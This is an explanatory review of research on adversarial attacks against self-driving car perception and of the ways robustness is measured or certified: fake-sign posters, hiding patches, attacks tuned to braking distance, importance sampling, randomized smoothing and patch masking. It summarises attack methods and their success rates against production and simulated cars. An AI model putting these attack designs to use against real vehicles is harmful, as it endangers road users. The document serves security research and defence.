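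By the same formula, driving slowly made the sign harder to hide. If a car needs one second to register a sign and can see it from 30 metres, an approach at 5 mph gives it about 13 chances to do so, and an approach at 25 mph gives it fewer than three. An attack that blocks each chance 90% of the time would hide the sign throughout 24% of the slow approaches and 75% of the faster ones. The car-park result may therefore understate the danger on an ordinary street.

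### A false sign that fools two cars

This formula favors false signs, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested on the road in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to design posters that a detector identifies as traffic signs but that look to most people like logos or street art. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought such an image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

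The team designed the posters using a public detector and then drove two production cars past them, ten times in each scenario. An observer in the back seat watched the display. In 97% of the runs, the car showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning for a sign that wasn't there. The team cleared the car's memory between runs so that a success in one run could not carry over to the next.

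Three older posters tested on the same simulated vehicle never made it stop in ten runs, while the new one made it stop in all ten. The older designs fooled the detector only at short range, about 15 metres for one of them, which was too late to affect the vehicle's decision. The new poster worked from 30 metres. Anyone who had tested only the older designs would have concluded that this vehicle was safe from false stop signs.

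The road tests measured what the cars displayed, which may differ from how the cars would have driven. The tests took place on a sunny afternoon. They included no hiding attacks, so they do not contradict the evidence that published hiding attacks usually fail on production cars.

### Missed frames and missed stops

Most research on attacks has tested only the perception component. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on driving software, reports that 74.6% of the works it covered tested components only. But a car acts on a sequence of frames, so a *tracker* links the detector's frame-by-frame results and retains an object through short gaps in detection. The survey cites a case in which even a 98% success rate against a detector could be too low to affect tracking.

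Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how much of an attack's effect remains after these later stages. They filmed printed stop signs with patches on them from 45 to 4 metres away, ran the videos through four detectors, and recorded how often each detector found the sign at each distance. Then they simulated a car approaching a stop sign and randomly dropped its detections to match the recorded rates. They tried five attacks at speeds from 25 to 35 mph, with ten runs each. In the cases where the car reliably stopped for a clean sign, none of the attacks made it run the stop sign, although the most effective attack had a 71% success rate against its detector.

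Distance explains this result. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. At 20 to 25 metres, one attack cut the detection rate from 80% to 38%, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames. The tracker had therefore registered the sign before the car had to brake.

Researchers still cite this study as a reason to test attacks on complete vehicles, for example in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026). But the contrast between 71% and zero exaggerates the protection that the rest of the car provides. The 71% comes from YOLOv2, an old detector that never found even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same distances, it missed clean signs 66% of the time, so the patch raised the miss rate by only about five percentage points.

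The zero result also depended on the simulated car's settings. In another test at 35 mph, with gentler braking, one of these attacks made the car run the sign in up to half of the trials.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances where a missed sign would prevent the car from stopping in time. This required some knowledge of the car's braking and its detector's range. They tested six combinations of detector and speed in which the original attacks had never made the car run the sign. The redesigned attacks made it do so in about 70% of trials. The average success rate against the detectors rose much less, from 55% to 74%.

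These results all come from simulation. Dropping detections at random is also a weakness, because real misses probably come in runs and the system stops tracking an object only after several misses in a row. Even so, both sets of results come from the same simulated car, so the difference between them is due to the design of the attack.

### Good perception scores before a crash

Even a low rate of missed frames can be dangerous, as Sadeghi and others at the British company Five AI showed in 2023. They altered the perception system's output, rather than the camera images, to see which mistakes would make the planning software crash the car.

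In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues built a statistical model of the errors that a leading camera-and-lidar detector typically makes. They tuned the simulated vehicle until 100 random samples of these errors caused no collision in any of five driving scenarios. By the rule of three, the true collision rate in each scenario could still have been up to about 3%.

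Next, a search algorithm looked for sequences of errors that caused a collision while scoring as high as possible on standard measures of perception quality. It found them in all five scenarios, and most scored above the 99th percentile of the real detector's scores on a held-out set of recorded drives. In one left turn, the sequence that led to the crash contained one missed detection out of about 390 and small errors in the other cars' positions and angles. Under the statistical model, the sequences were also comparatively likely, between the 95th and 99th percentiles.

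A likely-looking sequence of perception errors can still belong to a rare kind of failure. Sadeghi and colleagues found that small random changes to the sequences often removed the collision, so each dangerous region was small. They couldn't calculate the total probability of these regions, so they couldn't show whether it was above or below a given safety limit. They also didn't show that anyone at the roadside could make a real detector produce these errors. Their result does show that a system with an excellent average perception score and no failures in random tests can still crash in cases that a search can find.

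### Sensor fusion and end-to-end models

Combining cameras with lidar or radar makes attacks harder. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, drones and ground robots. They concluded that an error does harm only if it persists after the sensor data are combined and through the later stages of the software. For example, the system may discard a false object that the camera detects but the lidar does not. Whether an error does harm also depends on distance and the traffic situation.

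Later stages can also make an error worse. In one example from the review, a false vehicle appears too far ahead to cause hard braking by itself. But if it seems to be moving, the prediction software can project a path for it that conflicts with the car's own, making the car brake hard.

The review leaves out *end-to-end* models, in which a single trained system turns sensor data directly into a planned path or steering and braking. These models don't depend on a separate tracker to filter out brief errors. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two of them, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. The attacker had no access to the models and disturbed only the cameras. The driving score, which runs from 0 to 100, is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each collision or traffic violation.

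Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74. Blurring every camera frame, to imitate the effect of sound waves on a camera's image stabiliser, cut the scores to 0.13 and 1.5. Blurring one frame in four cut them to 18 and 26. The other sensors still worked, but they were not enough to protect either model. Nobody had optimised the blur against these models, although a person would easily notice it.

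The other attacks had erratic effects. Strong simulated electromagnetic interference in every frame stopped Transfuser almost immediately, but the same interference in every fourth frame left its score at 100. Interfuser did better under several attacks than without one, because it drove so cautiously on the clean run that it ran out of time. All the tests used one route of 1,130 metres. Many of the scores exactly match the penalty for one or two collisions on a completed route, which suggests that each setting was run only once. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to be due to chance in a single run, but the differences between the milder attacks could be.

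A poor clean baseline also makes it harder to interpret the results of *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models that reason in language. One of the models, Alpamayo 1.5, left the road so often without an attack that the attacks' effect on this failure was hard to measure. In some runs, an attack replaced one kind of failure with another.

*Off the Rails* (2026) tested three end-to-end planners against a printable patch on a recorded drive. Collision rates doubled from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and rose from 8.3% to 25% for the third. These figures are all multiples of one twelfth, so there may have been only a dozen test scenes, and the doubling would then mean two extra collisions per planner. Planners that collide in a sixth of the scenes without any attack are also a poor guide to how an accurate system would fare.

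### How much the attackers knew

The car-park tests are good evidence that someone who prints a hiding patch from a published paper will usually fail against a current production car. They are much weaker evidence about an adaptive attacker who has studied that car, because in both tests on production cars the researchers designed their patches on public networks and did not use the cars' responses to improve them.

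This is typical of research on complete vehicles. Nearly every attack reviewed in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) was made without prior knowledge of the system. Even with white-box access to the detector, two of the three hiding attacks had estimated success rates below 7%, so such access is not necessarily enough. In the 2023 simulations, designing the attack around the car's braking distance and its detector's range raised the success rate.

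An attacker can learn much of this by buying or renting the same model and testing patches on it in private. That is harder with a robotaxi, which isn't for sale. None of these experiments attacked a robotaxi, so they provide no attack success rate to compare with Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

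## Can more efficient sampling find the worst case?

Random driving finds failures slowly, and statisticians have long known how to speed up the search. Their methods can resemble an attack because the tester deliberately looks for scenes in which the car is likely to crash.

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws scenes from a distribution with more failures than ordinary traffic and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. A failure in scene $x$ counts as $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ failures, so if the tester made a scene a thousand times too common, each failure in it counts as a thousandth. After $n$ tests the estimated natural failure rate is

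$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c(x_i),$$

where $c$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. On average this equals the true rate, because $q$ cancels:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,c(x) = \mu(E).$$

The only condition is that the test can produce every failing scene that ordinary traffic can. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to cut test mileage, explains that the correction is necessary because the raw results may no longer represent real driving once the tester has changed the mix of scenes.

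Suppose one scene in 100,000 contains an unlit cyclist in heavy rain, and the system misses 20% of these cyclists but never fails otherwise. The system's natural failure rate is two per million scenes, and a random test of 10,000 scenes has a 98% chance of finding no failures. Now suppose the tester puts unlit cyclists in heavy rain in half of the 10,000 scenes. The system fails about 1,000 times, and each failure has a weight of $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$. The estimate is $1{,}000 \times 0.00002 / 10{,}000$, or two per million, with a standard error of about 3%. Random sampling would need about 550 million scenes to be as precise.

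An attacker who stages this scene raises its probability to 1. Each failure then has a weight of $1/0.5 = 2$, and the same 1,000 failures give a failure rate of 20%. The estimate differs only because the assumption about who chooses the scenes has changed.

The tester can do the second calculation only because the test included unlit cyclists. A stop sign with an optimised patch almost never occurs in ordinary traffic, so a tester who wants the natural failure rate has no reason to include one. If she did, its weight would be close to zero, so it would hardly affect the result. Importance sampling therefore estimates the same failure rate as mileage testing, but much faster.

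An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in almost every individual test. Suppose the system also fails in one ordinary scene in a million, for a reason nobody has thought of, so that the true rate is three per million. About 99.5% of tests would include no such failure among their 5,000 ordinary scenes and would still give an estimate of around two per million. The rest would give about 200 per million, because one failure in an ordinary scene has a weight of 2.

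### One search, two products

The tester has to know which scenes to make more common. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict which scenes these are. A well-trained system fails too rarely to provide many examples, so they used records of weaker versions from earlier in the system's training, which had failed more often. They tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid the walls of randomly shaped tracks, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from random starting poses.

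The search method drew many starting conditions from the usual distribution, ran the system only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the system failed. In the median case, this took 198 times fewer runs than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. A typical humanoid fell after 33 guided runs, compared with 110,000 random ones. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more runs than the humanoid's whole training.

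Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate failure rates by importance sampling. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are far smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate needs samples of every kind of failure that contributes to the rate, while a search can stop at the first one.

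The same predictor thus produces both a reproducible failure and an estimate of how often failures occur. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also separates finding failures from estimating their frequency, and notes that searches for single failures usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. An attacker needs only the reproducible failure. Uesato and colleagues point out that if a system's failure probabilities are known, the quickest way to make it fail is to run it repeatedly from the starting condition where failure is most likely. Goodfellow's attacker uses this strategy, finding one bad input and presenting it repeatedly.

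The guided search is still a poor substitute for an attacker, because Uesato and colleagues restricted it to the distribution on which the system was trained. It could choose a difficult track but could not add anything to the scene, such as paint on a wall.

A guided search also needs information about where failures are likely. The predictor works if the finished system fails in ways that resemble the failures of its weaker versions. Older rare-event methods need a graded score that shows how close each run came to failing. The classifier with the secret 40-pixel pattern provides neither. An image that matches 39 of the 40 pixels gets the same correct answer as one that matches 20, and earlier versions of the network may not have contained the pattern. A guided search for a flaw like this may therefore do no better than a random one.

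### Rare crashes in simulated traffic

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of Michigan, apply importance sampling to whole streets of simulated traffic in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They first build a model of human drivers, including their lapses of attention, and adjust it until the simulated drivers crash about as often as real ones. At each moment, the software looks for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test. It scores each manoeuvre that vehicle could make by multiplying the manoeuvre's natural probability by the chance that it would lead to a crash, and makes the high-scoring manoeuvres more common. All the other vehicles drive normally.

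The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps:

$$w = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)},$$

where $s_k$ is the traffic situation at step $k$ and $u_k$ is what the other drivers do in it. If a driver would naturally run a red light once in 10,000 opportunities and does so once in ten in the test, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. About 3,500 laps of a simulated test site produced an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about a thousand times the rate for a human driver. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one small roundabout, the car got stuck whenever another vehicle edged in at one relative position,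 a fault the developers have since fixed.

The car crashed once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulated driving would also have revealed the problem fairly soon, and this trial does not show how well the method would work on a car as safe as a good robotaxi. The trial also could not have found any perception failures, because Liu and colleagues bypassed the perception software and gave the car the true position of every object. The adversaries in what they call "naturalistic and adversarial" traffic are careless drivers. A manoeuvre that no human driver ever makes has a natural probability of zero, so it gets a score of zero and never appears.

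The weights are only as accurate as the model of ordinary traffic used to calculate them. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) treats realistic driving behaviour and a realistic mix of scenes as critical to reliable evaluation. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) avoids the problem by leaving out probabilities and measuring the volume of dangerous scenarios within the space of all possible scenarios. The crash rate is this volume with each scenario weighted by its probability.

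Without the weights, the result is a volume, which doesn't depend on how common a scene is. An attacker doesn't care about that either, but a volume is still a kind of average over possible images. Images with the 40-pixel pattern take up less than a trillionth of the volume of possible images, yet an attacker can add the pattern to any image.

Outside driving, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* to estimate the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion in the output of generative models. They argue that safe deployment depends on how often such events might happen, not on whether they can. That is reasonable for their problem, because the events come from the model's own randomness, but whether an event can happen matters a great deal if someone else can choose the conditions.

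### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable way a system can fail. A reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses a sequence of disturbances, such as raindrops that scatter the lidar beam. The sequence's score is the sum of the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, with a heavy penalty if the run ends without a failure. The most probable sequence that makes the system fail therefore scores highest.

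Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, adapted this to lidar perception, using recorded drives. In their simplest example, every lidar point on one turning car has a 10% chance of disappearing. The search found that losing 15 points in a single frame turned the car's perceived heading by almost 180 degrees, so the system predicted it would drive in the opposite direction. For comparison, they ran a modified version of a published attack, which removed 112 points over the whole sequence and hid the car completely.

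Each additional missing point makes a disturbance nine times less probable, since $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$. The attack removes 97 more points, so the failure it causes is more than $10^{90}$ times less likely than the other one. An engineer worried about random signal loss can ignore a failure that improbable. But the probability is irrelevant to someone with a device that suppresses lidar returns, because how hard it is to remove 112 points then depends on the device.

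They then added simulated rain to 123 scenes recorded in clear weather. Stress testing found tracking failures in 51% of the scenes with heavy rain and 32% with lighter rain, compared with 25% and 22% for random search. The attack, which removed points from other vehicles instead of simulating rain, caused failures in 69%. Delecki and colleagues discount these failures because such concentrated disturbances are unlikely in the real world, which is right for a study of rain.

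However, the attack found no failures in predicting where a correctly tracked vehicle would go, while stress testing found them in 29% of scenes. An attacker could also use failures that are likely to occur naturally, since one that ordinary rain can cause may be easy to reproduce. But a search that ranks failures by natural probability puts those that only deliberate effort can cause at the bottom.

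### Estimating the steepest slope

A more ambitious proposal was to estimate the worst case itself from random samples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates how much an image has to change before any attack could succeed.

A classifier gives each possible label a number and picks the label with the highest. Let $g(x)$ be the lead of the chosen label over a rival for image $x$, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of $g$ anywhere within a distance $R$ of the original image $x_0$. The lead can shrink by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so the rival cannot overtake after any change smaller than

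$$\beta = \min\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\; R\right).$$

If the lead is 2 and the steepest slope $L$ is 4, the image is safe up to a distance of 0.5. This reasoning is sound, but $L$ is hard to find because it is a maximum over a region with as many as 150,528 dimensions.

Weng and colleagues sampled the slope at 1,024 random points, kept the largest value, and repeated this 500 times. They then applied extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under this theory, if the maxima of large random samples settle into a stable pattern, they follow one of three families of curves. One family, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. They fitted a reverse Weibull curve to their 500 maxima and took its upper end as the estimate of $L$.

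The curves fitted well for nearly all images, and most scores were below the size of the smallest successful attack the researchers found, as they should be. But for one large network, Inception-v3, the score exceeded the size of a successful attack on up to 25% of the images. Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small, but each of these images still had an adversarial example within the distance that was supposed to be safe.

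Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample is a vulnerable network with an added step that rounds each input value to one of about 255 levels. Ordinary digital images already have only 256 levels, so the rounding hardly changes what the network can do or how easily an attacker can fool it. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps. Random samples land on the flat parts, so every measured slope is zero and CLEVER gives the network the highest possible score.

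The theory behind CLEVER doesn't cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which the theory does cover. If the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss all of them. This is an example of *gradient masking*, in which a network's slopes become useless for finding its errors even though the errors remain. Gradient masking can also happen by accident, when a computer rounds a very small slope to zero, and the tester then gets no warning that the score is wrong.

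In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that the score is meant for designers, who know how their network processes its input and can calculate the slopes as if there were no rounding step. On a 121-layer network, the average score against the easiest wrong label was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with it, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

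This reply deals with the staircase, but Goodfellow had already granted that users might get reasonable estimates if they knew what was hiding the slopes and could remove it. The reply does not help with slopes that nobody knows about. If the 40-pixel flaw were smoothed into a steep ramp, 512,000 random samples would still have only about one chance in two million of landing on the pattern, even with perfectly calculated slopes. A curve fitted to all the other slopes would show no sign of it.

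Extreme-value theory is better suited to extrapolating from the errors seen in testing to rarer errors of the same kind. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) uses it to estimate, from a small test set, how often a network's approximation error exceeds a threshold and by how much. These estimates do not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

### Robustness to most changes

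*Probabilistic robustness* gives up the claim about the worst case. It is the probability that a network's answer stays correct after a random change $\delta$ of limited size:

$$PR(x,\gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\,[\,f(x+\delta) = y\,], \qquad \|\delta\| \le \gamma,$$

where $f$ is the network, $y$ is the right answer, and the assessor chooses the distribution of $\delta$. A requirement might be that 99.9% of random changes of up to eight grey levels leave the reading of a stop sign correct.

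Its defenders, including Zhao, consider this the right target for accidental disturbances. An assessor can average the probability over the scenes the car encounters, then combine the result with an analysis of the rest of the system to estimate a rate of dangerous failures. The mere existence of an adversarial example can't be used this way.

According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), robustness to *all* changes can require arbitrarily many training examples, while robustness to *most* changes requires no more than ordinary training. If a carmaker gave up accuracy in everyday traffic to protect against changes that never happen by accident, more people might be hurt.

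*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 229 networks. The results below are for one network design and a standard set of small photographs. The random changes shift each pixel value by up to about eight grey levels, and the third column counts only images that the network classified correctly before the change.

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Correct after random changes | Correct under strong attack |
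|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0% |
| On images with random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0% |
| On attacked images | 83.8% | 99.6% | 46.3% |
| On attacks surrounded by many other errors | 86.4% | 99.7% | 44.0% |

Noise training removed more than half of the remaining failures under random changes but did nothing against a strong attack. Training on attacked images improved both results but lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 percentage points. The method in the last row follows Zhao's proposal to train on the attack with the widest region of errors around it, instead of the one that raises the network's loss most. It recovered some of the accuracy but took about five times as long to train. In most of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, training against attacks gave better results on both measures than training for probabilistic robustness alone. They cautiously suggest that there may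 be little practical need for separate methods.

Training for one goal can also work against the other. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) generates adversarial examples and weights each in proportion to $e^{-c\,\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the network's loss on the example and $c$ is a constant, so the most damaging examples get the least weight. With $c=1$, an example with a loss of 1 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a loss of 4. This suits random noise, which rarely produces the extreme examples, but it gives the least weight to the example that an attacker seeking the largest error would choose. The method consistently improved probabilistic robustness in the paper's experiments.

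## When can a worst-case claim be proved?

Random samples can support a claim about every input in a threat set, but only if engineers change the system. An ordinary classifier can have a flaw so narrow that no sample of practical size will land on it, like the secret 40-pixel pattern. *Randomized smoothing* converts the classifier into one that cannot have flaws that narrow. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for this method, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest one possible.

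The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image and adds fresh Gaussian noise to each. It runs the original classifier, called the base classifier, on every copy and returns the most common label. An attacker can still set the 40 pixels to the secret pattern, but the noise then scrambles their lowest bits, so almost every copy gets the right label.

The same thing happens with any narrow flaw. If an attacker changes the image by much less than the noise level $\sigma$, noisy copies of the changed image have almost the same distribution as noisy copies of the original, so the vote cannot change much.

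### From votes to a radius

Let $p$ be the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy "stop sign". An attacker now changes the image by $\delta$, which has length $\|\delta\|$. To find how far the vote share can fall, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst base classifier that is consistent with $p$. It has all its errors on the side toward which the attacker pushes, behind a flat boundary at right angles to the push. The vote share after the push is then

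$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

"Stop sign" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which is true for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For an ordinary classifier, the same expression only predicts the distance to the nearest error, and only if the boundary is flat. Smoothing makes a flat boundary the worst case, so $R$ is a guarantee for any base classifier. It holds even if a supplier has planted a backdoor in the base classifier, provided the carmaker adds the noise and counts the votes itself.

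Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the evaluator estimates it:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower limit for $p$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, put it into the formula and certify the resulting radius. Otherwise, abstain.

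With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a lower limit of 0.99, for example, the certified radius is 0.58.

The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the evaluator can conclude only that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$, or about $1 - 6.9/n$. This is the rule of three with a stricter confidence level. For 100,000 copies, this lower bound is 0.99993 and the radius is at most about $3.8\sigma$. Using a hundred times as many copies raises the maximum radius to only about $4.8\sigma$, and a radius of $10\sigma$ would take around $10^{24}$ copies.

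The practical way to get a larger radius is to add more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. With $\sigma = 0.25$, certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, so at most about half of such images were vulnerable to an attack of that size. Accuracy without an attack was 67%. With $\sigma = 1$, certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%.

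Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Prediction without certification, using 100 noisy copies, took 0.15 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels two metres in that time.

### Why the attacker cannot exploit the 0.1%

A natural failure rate is a probability over scenes, and an attacker can choose the scene. The 0.1% in the smoothing procedure is a probability over noise that the evaluator draws after the attacker has fixed the image. The chance that the procedure certifies too large a radius is therefore at most 0.1% for any image the attacker chooses.

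This argument requires noise that the attacker cannot predict. Computers usually generate noise from a starting number, and an attacker who knew that number could search for an image that causes a failure with that exact noise.

With an allowed error of one in a thousand, an attacker who submits 1,000 different images could get one wrong certificate on average. The evaluator can reduce this risk by lowering the allowed error to one in a billion, which reduces the ceiling only from $3.8\sigma$ to $3.5\sigma$.

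Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can still bring the vote close to a tie with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. The smoothed classifier's true answer remains correct, but the classifier will often abstain when it predicts from a limited number of copies. Abstaining may be as bad as a wrong answer when a car is approaching a stop sign.

### Checking every input by calculation

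A *robustness proof* can also be calculated from the network's weights, without sampling. A verifier starts with the range of values that each pixel may take and calculates the range of each neuron's output. Suppose a neuron computes $2a-b$, where $a$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier passes these ranges from layer to layer. If the lowest possible final score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change to the pixels can alter the answer.

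The ranges tend to become too wide, because this simple method allows a pixel to be bright for one neuron and dark for another, which is impossible. A conservative verifier then fails to prove robustness, even if the network is robust. An exact verifier splits the problem into smaller cases until it has proved each one or found an error, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with network size.

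An annual competition measures the progress of these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round, which ranked 13 tools. Its traffic-sign problems use three simplified networks whose weights are mostly +1 or −1, and pictures of at most 64 by 64 pixels. They cover nine pictures and five sizes of change to them, with a limit of eight minutes per problem. The object-detection problems use a version of YOLOv2 that has a much smaller network at its core and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. The competition also includes a full-size image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems use it, and some of those let the attacker change just one pixel.

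Verifiers are software and can be wrong too. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one, and some of its problems contain planted errors that are hard to find with standard attacks. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network computes with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues concede that their rules cannot fully settle cases very close to a decision boundary.

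Even for small driving networks, proofs can quickly become unavailable as the allowed changes to an image grow. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) covers two six-layer networks that process dashcam images, one detecting objects and the other selecting the car's action. Both are more than 96% accurate. The paper tests whether changes to an image could make their outputs break safety and common-sense rules that they had previously obeyed. Over five increasing sizes of change, the share of images with a proof fell from 96.8% to 92.7%, 82.6%, 6.2% and finally zero. The calculated bounds may have become too loose to provide a proof, so the zero doesn't mean that every image was open to attack.

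### A proof about steering in fog

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, come closer to a guarantee about driving. They trained four small networks to steer a simulated car directly from camera images. At points along the route, they took a clear image and a foggy one from the same position. They calculated how far the steering could drift for any blend of the two, from no fog to full fog, and did the same for night and low sun. One calculation covered 133 positions on an urban road and took a few minutes.

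The verifier has to cover only one unknown number per position, the strength of the fog, instead of thousands of independent pixel values. This makes the calculation manageable, but the guarantee covers fog and not an adversarial patch.

Intermediate conditions matter because steering errors can be larger there than at full strength. For a network trained only in clear conditions, the average steering error on the urban road was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog but 1.01 times at 41% strength. With low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at 60%. Checking only the full-strength images would have certified both cases, even though the car left its lane on every lap in both.

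However, the car left its lane at *full* strength, where the calculated error was within the tolerance, so the calculation missed something about the drive, possibly because it averages the error over the whole lap. Ghalan and colleagues chose the average because judging by the single worst image rejected networks that drove well. But an error of ten times the tolerance at one of the 133 positions adds less than a tenth of the tolerance to the average. They estimate that an error equal to the tolerance is enough to take the car out of its lane if it lasts 1.85 seconds. An attacker who only needs the car to leave its lane at one bend could therefore keep the average error well below the tolerance.

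### Masking out a patch

Smoothing and pixel ranges both suit small changes spread over an image, but a sticker is a large change in one place. A 32 by 32 pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. If the patch changes every colour value it covers by half the brightness scale, it moves the image by a distance of about 28, nine times the largest smoothing radius above.

PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, relies on the fact that such a patch can contain anything but can be in only one place. The defender prepares a set of masks that each blank out part of the image, chosen so that wherever a patch of the assumed size appears, at least one mask covers it completely. To certify a clean image, the defender applies every pair of masks and checks that the classifier gives the right label each time. With 36 masks, that means checking 630 pairs and the 36 single masks.

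Suppose every check succeeds, and an attacker then adds a patch. The defence classifies the patched image without a mask and with each single mask. If all the labels agree, they are right, because at least one mask has removed the patch. If some masks give a different label from the unmasked image, the defence tests each of these masks by adding every second mask in turn:

- If the first mask covers the patch, every second mask leaves an image that the defender has already checked, so the right label always comes back.
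- If the first mask misses the patch and gives a wrong label, one of the second masks will cover the patch and bring back the right label. The labels then disagree, and the defence rejects the wrong one.

If no label passes this test, the defence keeps the label of the unmasked image, which must then be right. An attacker who knows all of this still cannot change the result, as long as there is only one patch and it is no larger than assumed.

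*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) report these results on ImageNet for one patch covering about 2% of the image. All four defences use a vision transformer, a common type of image network. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser.

| Defence | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% | Lyu and colleagues |
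| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | Zhou and colleagues |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% | Lyu and colleagues |

Unlike smoothing, masking reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly, since the same type of network scored 84.8% without a defence. Certified accuracy depends heavily on the task. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy rises to 96.4% when there are ten easily distinguished categories instead of 1,000, and that figure may be a better guide to a system that reads only a few kinds of sign.

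PatchCleanser's 62.1% is a safer figure than CertMask's 75.5% because it rests on a complete argument. CertMask is much faster because it uses only one round of masks, placed so that exactly $k$ of them cover any patch. If the labels disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly $k$ times, or the majority label if there is none. Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover the patch often enough, but this does not guarantee that the vote returns the right label. Suppose $k=6$, and the six covering masks give the right label, as does a seventh that hides most of the patch. The right label then appears seven times, and there may be no label that appears exactly six times. In that case, CertMask returns the attacker's label if it has the majority.

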